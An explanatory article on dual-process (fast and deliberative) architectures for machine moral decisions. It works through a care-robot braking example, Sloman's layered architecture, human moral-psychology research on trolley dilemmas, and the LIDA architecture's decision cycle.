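# Dual-process architectures for fast and deliberate moral decisions in machines

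## Fast and slow moral decisions, and why a robot may need both

A dual-process architecture for moral decisions gives a machine two ways to decide what to do when its actions may hurt or wrong someone. The machine responds quickly when time is short and reasons more slowly when it has time. The idea comes from dual-process theory in psychology, which holds that human judgements come from two kinds of process, one fast and automatic, the other slow and effortful.

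*MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for the moral behaviour of agents that act over many steps, suggests that building both fast and deliberate processes into artificial agents may make their moral reasoning more sensitive to context and closer to that of people, though this has not yet been shown. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) proposes that a slow model work out justified decisions and a fast model learn to approximate them for use when there is no time for the full procedure.

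### A care robot with 0.81 seconds to choose

Whether a robot needs both processes depends on how much time it has. In an invented example, a care robot is carrying a bowl of hot soup through a ward at 1.5 m/s, roughly walking pace, when a frail person steps out 2 m ahead. If the robot brakes hard, at 2 m/s², it stops in time but may spill the soup on a patient sitting nearby. If it turns, the soup stays in the bowl, but the robot may knock the frail person down.

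Braking from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*, here 1.5²/(2 × 2) = 0.56 m. The robot can therefore travel 2 − 0.56 = 1.44 m before it has to brake, which takes 1.44/1.5 = 0.96 s. If the sensors take 0.15 s in total with the motors to register the person and respond, about 0.81 s remains. This is the decision deadline, the last moment at which a choice can still change the outcome, which here means stopping the robot before it reaches the person.

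Braking still helps after the deadline, because a robot that starts 0.2 s late hits the person at about 1.1 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s. The 0.81 s deadline assumes that the person stands still. If they keep walking towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, it falls to 0.38 s. Each option also has its own deadline. Braking more gently, at 1 m/s², would be less likely to spill the soup and might spare both people, but it takes 1.13 m, so the robot has to choose it within 0.43 s, and half a second of deliberation would be too long.

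Wallach, Franklin and Allen, in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, count rapid choices that put values into practice as ethical behaviour, along with the choices people agonise over. On that view the soup case is an ethical decision, even if one could object that it is only collision avoidance, because braking and turning put different people at risk. They also propose that an artificial moral agent should take into account as much ethically relevant information as it can in the time it has. For the care robot that means whatever fits into 0.81 s, and it should not spend all of that time deliberating if a good response is ready at the start.

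### What the fast and the slow process each do

The fast process maps a recognised situation to a response without comparing alternatives. The deliberative process represents several possible actions, evaluates them and chooses one before acting. Sloman (1996) made the same distinction in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, calling the two layers reactive and deliberative.

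In a reactive layer, a response fires as soon as its trigger condition holds, unless another reactive mechanism blocks it. Each response has its own circuit, so many can run in parallel. In the care robot, a person in the path could trigger the brake almost at once. This works well in situations the designer foresaw, but those may not include the one with the soup.

A deliberative layer can combine actions in new ways for a situation that nobody prepared for. It tests these combinations on an internal model, where a bad plan hurts no one. Sloman argued that this requires memory that can hold temporary structures, such as alternative plans, while the layer compares them. The search can become large, because choosing *K* times from *N* kinds of component gives on the order of *N*^*K* combinations. Five manoeuvres over six time steps already make 5⁶ = 15,625 sequences. Different problems must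 also share one general-purpose facility, so a robot busy planning its medicine round may have no spare capacity when the person steps out.

The boundary is less clear than these definitions suggest. Suppose the robot has a neural network in which "brake" and "turn" each build up activation and the stronger one wins. Some researchers would call that deliberation. Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, called it only "proto-deliberative", because he used "deliberation" to mean considering and comparing plans of several steps. He added that a suitably trained system without deliberation can produce the same behaviour as one with it, but must store many more special cases. That should worry anyone who has to judge a finished robot, because they can't tell from a run of good choices on the ward which kind of process made them.

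Sloman's third layer, meta-management, monitors and controls deliberation. It keeps records of problems and decisions and evaluates them against general aims, such as not wasting time on problems that turn out to be unsolvable or using a slow strategy when a faster one is available. In the care robot, a meta-controller, the component that decides whether to accept the fast answer or spend time deliberating, would naturally belong in this layer. Sloman pointed out that monitoring a process may be incompatible with running it fast on dedicated circuits, so the higher layers may receive a simplified and possibly misleading account of what happens below.

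Sloman later added alarms to the design. In *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2008), he described an alarm as always on but normally only monitoring. In an emergency it can redirect many other parts of the system at once, for instance to slow down or change direction. It has to rely on pattern recognition instead of reasoning to be quick enough, so it will sometimes fire when there is no danger and sometimes miss a real one. Training can reduce both errors. Meta-management also determines when an alarm may interrupt.

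These layers are parts of a cognitive architecture, a fixed arrangement of memory, perception, attention and action selection meant to support many kinds of thinking. Sloman disliked the word "fixed" because a human architecture grows over many years. LIDA, by the computer scientist Stan Franklin, is the architecture that researchers have worked out most fully for moral decisions.

### Two ways to put a value on braking

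A robot also needs a way to tell better actions from worse ones. The field borrows two terms for this from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward and punishment. An action's model-free value comes from past reward or punishment, and the system uses it without predicting the action's consequences. A model-based value comes from predicting those consequences. *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2026) describes a theory by the psychologists Cushman and Crockett in which intuitive moral rules such as "do not kill" are model-free values, while cost–benefit reasoning is model-based.

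Suppose the care robot has spent months carrying linen and has learned a value of 0.8 for braking when someone is in the way. A standard learning rule moves the stored value *Q* a fraction α of the way towards each new reward *r*:

*Q* ← *Q* + α(*r* − *Q*)

With α = 0.1, one bad scald that scores −1 lowers the value from 0.8 to 0.62. Braking still looks like a good idea, and the patient already has the burn. A model-based calculation works forwards instead. For each action *a* it takes every outcome *o* that might follow, multiplies the probability of the outcome by its utility *U*, meaning how good or bad it is, and adds up the results:

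*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

This approach can account for the soup before anyone gets hurt, but only if the model includes it. It also takes longer, and any errors in the probabilities carry over into the decision.

### Four distinctions that often run together

Fast moral decisions need not be emotional, rule-based and learned, nor slow ones reasoned, outcome-based and programmed, though some papers draw parts of this contrast. A table in *How automation level influences moral decisions of humans collaborating with industrial robots* lists System 1, a common name for the fast process, as intuitive, emotional and deontological (based on duties and prohibitions), and System 2, the slow one, as rational and utilitarian (based on which outcome is best for everyone). The same table describes System 2 as "rule-based", whereas *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) assigns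 fixed rules to System 1 and typically associates System 2 with maximising the utility of outcomes. The disagreement is partly verbal, since rules of logic are not moral rules. These classifications do not imply that a robot's fast layer should be a list of prohibitions, or that all concern for consequences has to wait for the slow layer.

Fast judgments need not be emotional. Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, gives the example of linguistic intuitions, where a speaker hears at once that a sentence is ungrammatical but feels little about it. Conversely, being torn between two options is an emotion that arises only during effortful deliberation. Sloman adds grief and jealousy, which can last for years and lie dormant for most of that time. The care robot's braking response can be arbitrarily fast without involving anything that resembles a feeling.

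The pairing of fast with rules and slow with outcomes has done more damage, because it belongs to the best-known dual-process theory of moral judgement, that of the psychologist Joshua Greene. Kahane's counterexample comes from Kant, who held that one must not lie even to prevent a murder. Most people find it obvious that one should lie, so their quick answer favours the better outcome, and refusing to lie goes against intuition. A robot's fast responses can also favour better outcomes. If engineers work out in advance that hard braking does the least harm across thousands of simulated encounters, and then store the response "person ahead, brake", the robot can minimise expected harm without comparing outcomes at the moment of use.

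Slow thinking about rules is just as common. *Sidetracked by trolleys* argues that in the standard dilemmas, where one death saves five people, it takes no effort to see that five is more than one, so any special effort probably goes into weighing competing moral considerations. The care robot could face a similar problem. It has a duty not to scald a patient and a duty not to knock anyone down, and deciding which should take priority may take longer than counting the people at risk.

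Cheung and colleagues analysed data from 380 people who had rated how they decided particular moral dilemmas. Reliance on rules, cost–benefit reasoning, intuition and deliberation came out as four separate factors. People who relied more on rules reported relying somewhat less on intuition (a correlation of −0.31), which is the opposite of what the two columns predict. Cost–benefit reasoning was correlated with deliberation at 0.68, but some of that may come from the wording, since the items meant to measure deliberation ask about anticipated consequences and about pros and cons. All of these findings rest on self-report, so they depend on how well people can tell how they made their decisions.

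Emotion can also support judgements based on outcomes rather than rules. Pity for someone in pain, for example, pushes directly towards the outcome with less pain. According to Kahane, Greene himself has speculated that utilitarian judgements originate in immediate emotional responses to harm.

The remaining distinction, between learned and programmed processes, concerns how a process got into the machine, not how fast it runs. Sloman stated explicitly that automatic triggering can run on a neural network, condition–action rules, ordinary procedure calls or a hard-wired circuit. For example, a bumper switch that cuts the motors is fast without being trained, while a slow planner may depend on a learned model of how soup moves in a bowl. In machine ethics, Wallach and colleagues call an approach top-down if designers implement rules or a moral theory, and bottom-up if the behaviour comes from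 learning, development or evolution. They observe that top-down theories are generally deliberative, but that designers can still implement individual duties as reactive responses.

A fast process can be learned from a slow one. Sloman proposed moving solutions that deliberation has worked out into the reactive layer, as happens when a person learns to drive. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* presents a more recent version of this idea, in which a deliberative model trains a fast one. The fast model cannot justify its choices, but the deliberative model can reconstruct the reasoning afterwards. These explanations should be treated with some caution because they give the reasons the deliberative model would have had. If the fast model has copied it badly, those reasons support a different decision from the one the fast model made.

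### Where the idea came from

Research on fast and deliberate moral decisions in machines draws on three lines of work. The first is Sloman's, which began with the question of what a complete human-like agent would need. Sloman (1998), in *Damasio, Descartes, Alarms and Meta-management*, had already combined the three layers with global alarms. The second is human dual-process research, which supplied the terms System 1 and System 2. Kennedy (2022), in *Metacognitive Agents for Ethical Decision Support*, matches these to reactive and deliberative processing. According to *Dual process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), the dual-process theory of moral judgement that grew out of this research "gets much right, but needs revision". The third is machine ethics, the attempt to build moral considerations into computer systems, which had precursors in the early 1990s and took shape as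 a field from about 2000. Wallach and colleagues combined the three lines in LIDA by applying Sloman's division into reflexive, deliberative and self-monitoring behaviour to moral decisions.

### What the designer has to decide

The builder of the care robot has to make several decisions, roughly in this order. The first is what to copy from people, whose quick judgements may be worth copying for their speed but not for their biases. The next is which architecture will hold the parts. The fast response needs a source, whether hand-written rules, training or past deliberation, and has to be ready well within 0.81 s. Deliberation needs a form that the robot can interrupt at the deadline and still get a usable answer from. The meta-controller needs a test for when more thought is worth the time, given that the robot can no longer stop gently after 0.43 s.

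The two processes will sometimes produce different answers. For example, the robot may already be braking when the planner selects a turn. The designer has to decide which answer takes priority and how late the robot may still switch. If a language model does the deliberating, the designer also needs to know whether extra reasoning improves its moral choices or only changes them. Finally, before the robot is used on a ward, someone has to test whether its fast response is reliable when deliberation finishes too late to correct it.

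## Choosing what to copy from human moral psychology

To build a care robot that judges as people do, a designer has to know how people judge, and psychologists disagree about that. Jonathan Haidt, Joshua Greene and Fiery Cushman have each given an account that a designer could copy, and the three lead to quite different robots.

### Three accounts and the robots they imply

In Haidt's social intuitionist model, automatic emotional responses produce most moral judgements, and reasoning usually comes afterwards to justify them. People often struggle to give a reason that supports their verdict. For instance, many condemn consensual incest between siblings by pointing to some harm it might cause, and still condemn it after accepting that it caused none. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) points out that a theory in which one process makes the judgements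 predicts that people will judge much the same in a hurry as at leisure. A robot built this way would decide with its fast process and use the slow one to write explanations. If a nurse asked why it had braked, it would give a fluent explanation that had played no part in its decision.

Greene's dual-process theory grew out of two thought experiments. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen, and you can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, you can save the five only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people would flip the switch but few would push, although both actions kill one person to save five. Greene argues that pushing someone to their death sets off an automatic emotional response, which favours rules and rights, while controlled reasoning favours the better outcome. A person who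 decides to push has to override the emotional response, which takes time. If the care robot copied this theory, it would have a fast layer of prohibitions, such as never steering into a person, and a slow layer that could overrule them by adding up harms.

Cushman kept two processes but dropped the contrast between emotion and reason. He argued that both processes need emotion, because knowing that five is more than one doesn't move anyone to act unless they care about the five. Both also need to process information, since even the automatic process has to detect that a case involves a push. In his version, the automatic process uses an action's model-free value and the controlled process uses its model-based value. This is the easiest of the three accounts to implement in software, because Cushman took both kinds of value from machine learning.

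### Why pushing feels worse than flipping a switch

Cushman's explanation of the two trolley cases starts with childhood experience. Most people have shoved someone on a playground, or watched it happen, and it usually led to tears and a scolding. Suppose each scolding counts as −1 and the learning rate is 0.1. After 20 scoldings, the stored value of pushing someone has fallen from 0 to −(1 − 0.9²⁰) = −0.88. Flipping a switch has rarely hurt anyone, so its value stays near 0.

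The model-based process treats the two cases alike, because both trade one death for five. If saving four lives on balance counts as +1, and a person gives the model-based value a weight *w* and the model-free value *Q* the rest, the case for acting is

*w* × 1 + (1 − *w*) × *Q*

This equals *w* for the switch, which is positive for anyone who gives outcomes any weight. For the push, it is positive only if *w* is above 0.47. The scale is invented, but the example shows how one mechanism could lead people to largely agree about the switch and disagree about the push.

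In real life the punishment may come some time after the push. Temporal difference learning, the algorithm Cushman has in mind, handles the delay by treating the value of the next step as if it were a reward. The negative value then spreads backwards from the punishment to the crying, and from the crying to the push. Hardly anyone has experience of pushing a stranger off a bridge, so Cushman's account also requires people to learn such values by watching others and by being told, and he cites evidence that they do.

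Physical contact explains only part of the difference. People also object more to a death that serves as the means of saving the five than to one that is a side effect, even when the physical action is the same. The stranger's body stops the trolley, whereas the man on the side track plays no part in saving the five. Cushman explains this by proposing that model-free values attach to mental steps as well as movements. Anyone who plans to use the stranger as a buffer has to adopt the subgoal "harm this person", which has usually ended badly in the past, while "divert the trolley" has no such history. He explains in a similar way why people judge killing more harshly than letting die, since the model-free system mainly stores values for actions and few for doing nothing.

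The best evidence for action values comes from harmless actions. When people hit a plastic pipe under someone's trouser leg with a hammer, knowing that it is a pipe, their blood vessels constrict, which is a sign of aversion. The response is weaker when they watch someone else do it. Expected outcomes can't explain this aversion, because nobody expects any harm. The account also predicts that shoving someone with your backside should seem less wrong than shoving them equally hard with your hands, because people rarely use their backsides to harm others. Cushman left this prediction for future research.

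A care robot learns its action values from its own history, such as months of carrying linen, without a human childhood, so it may ignore things that every person minds. It also does not have to copy the human tendency to judge harmful inaction more leniently than harmful action, because a designer can list "keep going" among the robot's actions and give it a value like any other.

### What the brain scans could show

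Greene and colleagues first tested the dual-process theory in 2001 by scanning people's brains while they judged "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge and "impersonal" ones like the switch. The personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that researchers then linked to emotion, and the impersonal ones produced more in areas they linked to working memory. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object that this compares types of dilemma rather than the answers people gave, so the scans did not show that people who would push someone off the footbridge and people who would not were using different processes.

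People also took longer to call the personal harms appropriate, which seemed to reflect the time needed for an override. Greene (2009) later conceded that critics had convincingly refuted this interpretation, but maintained that the theory had other support. Jonathan Baron and colleagues offered the simpler explanation that rare answers take longer. They found no difference in speed on dilemmas where people were equally likely to give either answer.

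In 2004, Greene's group compared brain activity between different answers to the personal dilemmas. When people accepted the harm, a part of the prefrontal cortex that the group linked to abstract reasoning and control was more active, as the theory predicted. A region they had linked to emotion was also more active, which the theory did not predict. Quinlan and Cohen object more broadly that these regions take part in many kinds of task, so activity in one of them is poor evidence of what the person was doing.

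The dilemmas were also a problem. *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* describes a check in which 18 lay judges gave their unreflective answers to nine of Greene's personal dilemmas. In three of the nine, neither answer was clearly intuitive, and in a fourth the intuitive answer was the outcome-based one. To separate intuitiveness from content, Kahane and his colleagues added dilemmas where following the rule is counterintuitive, such as refusing to lie even when lying would prevent harm. Accepting the push and refusing to lie, both counterintuitive answers, were associated with strikingly similar patterns of brain activity. The differences that earlier studies had attributed to rules and outcomes came almost entirely from how intuitive each answer was. These samples are small, however, and *Cold or calculating?*, which used both kinds of dilemma, scanned 16 people.

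### Judging in a hurry

Experiments that interfere with deliberation are an important source of support for Greene's theory, as *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) notes. If outcome-based answers need slow reasoning, people who can't reason properly should give fewer of them.

In 2008, Greene and colleagues had 82 people search for digits while judging moral dilemmas. The extra task slowed outcome-based answers by an average of 0.75 s but did not slow rule-based ones, which the group took as support for a dual-process account. For designers, it also matters that the task did not reduce the number of outcome-based answers.

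Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, were the first to directly limit how long people had to answer. Their 67 psychology students either had at most 8 seconds to answer or had to wait 3 minutes first. Hurried students accepted less harm, but only in three dilemmas where someone kills an innocent person at close quarters as a means to an end. In a second experiment, 80 students answered either as quickly as they could or after as much thought as they liked. The result was nearly the same, with 50% rule-based answers in the quick group and 32% in the other.

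Tinghög and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer within 35 seconds, and the other half had to wait at least that long before answering. The table gives the proportion of answers that accepted the harm.

| Experiment | Dilemmas | Hurried | Unhurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 students, 8 s limit or 3 min wait | Personal, harm as a means | 48% | 69% |
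| | Personal, harm as a side effect | 79% | 74% |
| | Impersonal | 58% | 65% |
| 1,102 people, 35 s limit or 35 s wait | Switch | 66% | 59% |
| | Footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| | Poisonous fumes in a hospital | 59% | 55% |
| | Overloaded lifeboat | 46% | 51% |

The larger experiment found no significant effect of time pressure across the four dilemmas combined. In the footbridge dilemma, the case Greene's theory was meant to explain, time pressure made people more willing to push. Careless answers might explain part of that, because guessing moves any percentage towards 50, but they can't explain the switch case, where the percentage moved away from 50. In a separate experiment with 311 people in Sweden, the same researchers tired participants out or had them memorise seven-digit numbers, and again found no overall effect.

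It's hard to say how much of this was fast thinking. Suter and Hertwig's students read each dilemma for about 27 s before the 8 s began, and then answered in under 3 s on average, so they may have made up their minds while reading. Another 34 students spent 3 minutes on a distracting task and then answered intuitively. They gave rule-based answers 31% of the time, exactly as often as those who had deliberated for 3 minutes, so conscious reasoning may not have caused the difference. Neither experiment required anyone to take in a scene and respond within 0.81 s, as the care robot must.

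Comparing two groups also can't show whether anyone changed their mind. *The intuitive greater good* (Bago and De Neys, 2018) avoided this problem with a two-response method. Participants answer a dilemma at once, then think about it for as long as they like and answer again. On Greene's account, people who end up accepting the harm should often reject it at first and then correct themselves. In the paper's four studies, many of them had already given the outcome-based response in their first answer.

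People who give the rule-based answer also seem to be intuitively sensitive to what the greater good requires, according to *Dual processes and moral conflict*. This fits a proposal by Burcu Gürçay and Baron that both answers come to mind early, neither before the other, and compete. Which answer wins depends on the person and the dilemma.

Reflection can also favour rules. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on a study in which thinking about the reasons for a choice made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. This is close to the reverse of what Greene's theory predicts.

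Nobody has yet reconciled all these results. According to the lecture notes *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement*, the findings of Bago and De Neys and those of a 2017 study by Gawronski and colleagues each conflict with the dual-process theory, and also appear to conflict with each other.

### Do better reasoners favour outcomes?

Another test of the theory is whether people who reason more, or better, give more outcome-based answers. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) examined this in eight studies with 4,204 people, using questionnaires, reasoning tasks and measurements of brain anatomy.

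They first had to deal with an ambiguity, because someone who would push the stranger may care a lot about the five or may simply not mind hurting people. Several of the studies therefore used process dissociation, which adds dilemmas where the harm would not serve any greater good. There, concern for outcomes and aversion to harm both lead a person to refuse. If *U* is the probability that concern for outcomes decides the answer, and *D* the probability that aversion to harm decides it when concern for outcomes does not, then

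*P*(refuse | harm is pointless) = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

*P*(refuse | harm saves more people) = (1 − *U*) × *D*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *U*, which can then be used to find *D*. Suppose two people each refuse to cause harm half the time when it would save more people. One refuses pointless harm 80% of the time, which gives *U* = 0.30 and *D* = 0.71. The other refuses it 95% of the time, which gives *U* = 0.45 and *D* = 0.91. The second person cares more about outcomes and is more averse to harm, even though both refuse equally often in the trolley cases.

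Patil and colleagues found that better and more reflective reasoners preferred outcome-based solutions but were no less averse to harm. This is the best behavioural support for dual-process theory. It is a correlation between people, though, and doesn't show that anyone needs to reason at the moment of choice, since a habitual reasoner might already have the outcome-based answer ready. *Bright mind, moral mind?* also reports three studies in which intelligence was unrelated to outcome-based judgement. Quinlan and Cohen add that the equations used to score these judgements leave no room for mistakes, so someone who tries to save the most people but gets confused is scored as less concerned with outcomes.

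### Learning when someone else gets hurt

Most of these studies measure what people think about imaginary deaths. In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) used real electric shocks to see which kind of value people rely on. They analysed 9,792 choices by 36 people. In each round, a participant chose one of two images. The chosen image led to one coloured zone about 70% of the time and otherwise to another. The participant then made a second choice inside the zone, which led to a shock or no shock. The shocks went to the participant in some blocks and to a stranger in others.

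The unusual routes distinguish the two ways of learning. Suppose the image you choose takes you to the zone it rarely leads to, and you get a shock there. A model-free learner then avoids that image because a shock followed it, while a model-based learner keeps choosing it because the other image leads to that zone more often.

People used both model-based and model-free strategies, but the model-free pattern was stronger when the shocks were for the stranger, mainly because participants switched more often after causing pain. The study's computer model gave model-based values a weight of 0.55 for shocks to oneself and 0.45 for shocks to the stranger. A shift of that size would turn "push" into "don't push" in the invented footbridge example. However, this is one small experiment, and the model-based strategy produced no better results in this version of the task, so participants had little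 reason to make the effort.

The participants' tendency to switch is an unattractive pattern to copy. For example, corridor A might usually take the care robot to a quiet ward and corridor B to a crowded one. If a closed door one day diverted the robot from A to the crowded ward, where it bumped into a patient, a robot that copied the participants would avoid A from then on and end up among the crowds more often.

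### How much of the theory survives

In *Dual process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, Greene himself now accepts that the dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one. He still holds that two distinct processes produce the competing answers, mostly because of evidence from people with brain damage. In one study, six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region important for emotion in decisions, accepted more harm for the greater good in cases like the footbridge. Patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, have tended to accept less.

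Quinlan and Cohen do not accept that the evidence establishes even two processes. In their view, researchers who label an answer "utilitarian" or "deontological" have already assumed that people use only those two kinds of reasoning, that each kind always leads to the same choice, and that nobody makes errors. If half the participants flip the switch, the split could come from two processes, one process that errs half the time, or guessing. This is a serious objection to inferring a process from a single answer. It has less force against the evidence from patients, because it's hard to see how one error-prone process would err in opposite directions after damage to different brain regions.

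A designer can claim some human precedent for valuing actions in two ways, but none for putting rules in the fast layer and consequences in the slow one. People's quick answers often favour the better outcome, and reflection sometimes makes them more attentive to rules.

### From how people judge to how a robot should

Even if we had a settled theory of human moral judgement, we would still have to decide whether machines should copy that judgement. If pushing someone feels worse than flipping a switch because of childhood experiences with pushing, a robot with the same values might be more careful with its arm than with an automatic door it closes by radio, even though the door could also injure a patient. Greene has argued that outcome-based judgements are more reliable, but that is an ethical claim that brain scans alone can't establish.

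The designer would also have to choose which people to copy. In Tinghög and colleagues' experiments, men gave outcome-based answers 53.0% of the time and women 44.2%. This 8.8-percentage-point gap is larger than the 3.3-point gap between hurried and unhurried answers in the time-pressure experiment.

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues for three reasons that Greene's theory suits artificial agents better than Haidt's. One is that Greene ties the two processes to established ethical theories, deontology and consequentialism. But an engineer can program a robot to follow either theory directly, without going through psychology, and the link between these theories and fast and slow processing is the part of Greene's account that has held up worst. Another reason is that empirical studies confirm the dual-process model, but the paper he cites for this is from 2010, before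 the large time-pressure experiment and the two-response studies. The third is that Greene's theory focuses on reasoning, whereas Haidt's relies on intuitions. Automatic responses are half of Greene's theory, however, and a robot with 0.81 s would need that half most.

All three reasons assume that a human decision process can carry over to machines, as Passamonti openly states. He then argues that such machines can't be moral agents, because no one can guarantee that their reasoning will ever finish. In the soup case, at least, the robot can get around this by keeping a fast response ready and using it at the deadline, whether or not deliberation has finished. That is a better reason for two processes than any of his three, and it would hold even if people had only one process.

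## How the LIDA architecture makes a moral decision

LIDA (Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent) combines ready responses with deliberation. Franklin's group developed it as a general model of human thinking. It extends IDA, a working program that found new postings for US sailors at the end of a tour of duty. Wallach and colleagues argue that LIDA can make many moral decisions with the same mechanisms it uses for any other decision. A care robot running LIDA would choose between braking and turning much as it chooses between recharging its battery and fetching linen.

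### Global workspace theory

LIDA implements global workspace theory, which the neuropsychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 to explain what consciousness does. On this theory, the nervous system consists of many specialised processes running in parallel. Some interpret sensory input, and others form coalitions that compete for attention. The winning coalition occupies the global workspace, and its contents go out to all the other processes so that any of them can help with a response.

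Baars takes those contents to be what a person is conscious of at that moment. In LIDA, "conscious" means only that the system has broadcast a piece of information, whether or not the machine experiences anything.

A broadcast is useful for moral decisions because different processes may hold the relevant information. In the care robot, one process may detect that the person ahead is unsteady while another tracks the soup. But only one coalition can win at a time, and it may not be the most important one. In *Consciousness and Ethics* (2011), Wallach, Allen and Franklin point out that a sudden loud noise may take over attention for a moment even when an enemy or a predator is near. A dropped tray could similarly distract the robot from a person in its path.

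### One cycle, from sensing to acting

LIDA runs in short cycles, each ending with one action. Suppose a cycle begins just as the frail person steps out in front of the care robot.

Feature detectors pick out simple features from the sensor data and pass activation to perceptual memory, a network whose nodes stand for things like objects, people, actions and feelings, and whose links stand for the relations between them. Each node has a base level of activation, which reflects how useful it has been in the past, and a current level, which reflects how relevant it is now. Nodes whose total activation exceeds a threshold make up the percept. With a threshold of 0.7, a "person" node with a base level of 0.3 and a current level of 0.5 enters the percept. A "hot soup" node might have the same current level but miss the threshold because its base level is only 0.1, as the robot has mostly carried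 linen.

The percept then enters the workspace, where it can cue memories. The robot picked up the soup a minute ago, so its memory of doing so may bring the soup back into the workspace. Small programs called codelets, each with one job, combine the percept, the retrieved memories and whatever remains of the last cycle's model into a new model of the situation.

This model may contain more than the robot can consider at once. Attention codelets each search it for a particular kind of content and form coalitions around what they find. In the example, "person ahead" might have an activation of 0.9 and "soup near a patient" 0.6, so "person ahead" wins.

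LIDA broadcasts the winner to all its modules, but mainly to procedural memory, which holds schemes. Each scheme has a context, an action, an expected result, and an activation that estimates how likely the action is to produce that result in that context. Schemes whose context fits the broadcast go to action selection, which chooses one. Sensory-motor memory then carries out its action.

"Person ahead" fits the schemes for braking hard and for turning. The scheme for braking gently when carrying something that can spill requires the soup in its context, but the soup has just lost the competition for broadcast. The soup may be in the next broadcast, but by then the robot could already be braking hard and scald the patient, even though its workspace contained the information needed to avoid this.

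Wallach and colleagues estimate that a cycle takes about 300 ms in people. Cycles overlap, so five to ten can occur each second. If a new one starts every 100 ms, three are running at any time. Only the broadcast and the choice of action have to happen one after another. At this rate the robot could make a new choice every 0.1 to 0.2 s, but each choice would rest on sensor data about 0.3 s old, and the robot travels 0.45 m in that time. The figures are a hypothesis about human thinking, and Wallach and colleagues describe the neuroscientific evidence for such cycles as considerable but not conclusive. A fast computer could run shorter cycles.

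### Feelings as values

In LIDA, only feelings motivate a robot to act. Each feeling is a node in perceptual memory with a fixed valence, either positive or negative. Distress at running out of air is a negative node, and relief at the next breath is a separate, positive one. The node's activation represents how strong the feeling is at that moment. Emotions are feelings that include some thought, such as embarrassment at having said the wrong thing.

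A feeling becomes a value when it forms links to a person, a thing or an action. If the robot spills soup and registers a patient's cry in the same cycle, it may link the spill to distress. This link soon fades unless it comes to attention, which strengthens it each time.

Feelings influence almost every later step of the cycle. They help retrieve memories, and they add activation to schemes and to the coalitions that compete for attention. Suppose the schemes "brake hard" and "turn" fit the broadcast equally well, at 0.5, and concern for the person ahead has an activation of 0.4. If this concern is part of the context of "brake hard" but not of "turn", braking rises to 0.9 and wins without any rule about patients. Feelings can also change how the body carries out an action, as when an angry person squeezes a drink can too hard.

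These values resemble the model-free values in Cushman's theory, and experience can attach them to the wrong things. Wallach and colleagues warn that negative feelings may attach automatically to anyone outside the agent's own group and become prejudices. If confused patients often shout at the care robot, it might learn to avoid them, even though they may need it most. Wallach and colleagues want deliberation to strengthen good tendencies and weaken bad ones. They leave open whether a number that represents a feeling can do everything in a decision that an actual feeling does.

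### Four routes to an action

A LIDA agent can arrive at an action in four ways. Wallach and colleagues illustrate these with driving and estimate their speeds in people.

| Route | How it works | Speed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A learned danger pattern triggers a stored action directly | Under 50 ms | Braking when a car cuts in |
| Automatized action | Each action sets off the next without a broadcast | At least as fast as a single-cycle choice | Small corrections to the steering |
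| Single-cycle choice | One broadcast, then action selection | Five to ten a second | Turning left at the right street |
| Deliberation | A series of broadcasts over many cycles | Seconds or much longer | Planning the route to the airport |

An alarm bypasses the workspace, the competition for attention, and action selection, and runs in parallel with the normal cycle. If an alarm made the care robot brake hard after 0.05 s, the robot would stop 1.14 m short of the frail person. However, memories and rules enter the process in the workspace, so nothing the robot remembers about the soup could affect this response. To make an alarm take account of soup, a designer has to include soup in the pattern that triggers it.

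Automatized actions come from practice. For a runner on a clear pavement, each stride sets off the next, so the runner can listen to music and only has to check the pavement now and then. The care robot could steer along an empty corridor in the same way.

In a single-cycle choice, the agent unconsciously selects an action based on conscious information, as when a driver consciously reads a street name and then turns without thinking. Schemes compete on activation alone, much like the competing "brake" and "turn" signals that Sloman called only proto-deliberative. After a single cycle of 0.3 s, the care robot can still brake gently and stop 0.2 m short of the person, provided the broadcast included the soup.

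Wallach and colleagues think that people make almost all their decisions in a single cycle, including moral ones.

### Deliberating about a copy of Photoshop

LIDA's account of deliberation comes from the psychologist William James, who in 1890 described a voluntary decision as an argument between ideas. Some ideas propose an action, and others object to it or support it. In LIDA, an attention codelet fills each of these roles by bringing its idea to attention.

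In Wallach and colleagues' example, you have learned to use Photoshop at work, where your company pays for the licence, and you would like a copy on your home computer. A proposer codelet proposes this. When the proposal wins the competition to be broadcast, it activates a scheme for deliberating. The scheme's first step creates a timekeeper, starts its timer and writes the proposal into the workspace.

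The proposal then cues the rule "thou shalt not steal", because copying is linked to stealing in your memory for facts. LIDA also stores rules in this memory, using the same kind of nodes and links as everything else. An objector codelet combines the rule with the proposal into a coalition whose message is that copying Photoshop would be stealing. If this coalition wins a later broadcast, the timer stops and resets.

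A supporter might now restart the timer by adding that you would use the program for work that benefits the company. An objector counters that you would also use it for personal projects, and a supporter adds that most of the work would still be for the company. Supporters can also use rules. The argument ends when the timer runs out with no objection to a proposal. The proposed action then goes to action selection with a high activation, and only a crisis or an alarm is likely to stop it.

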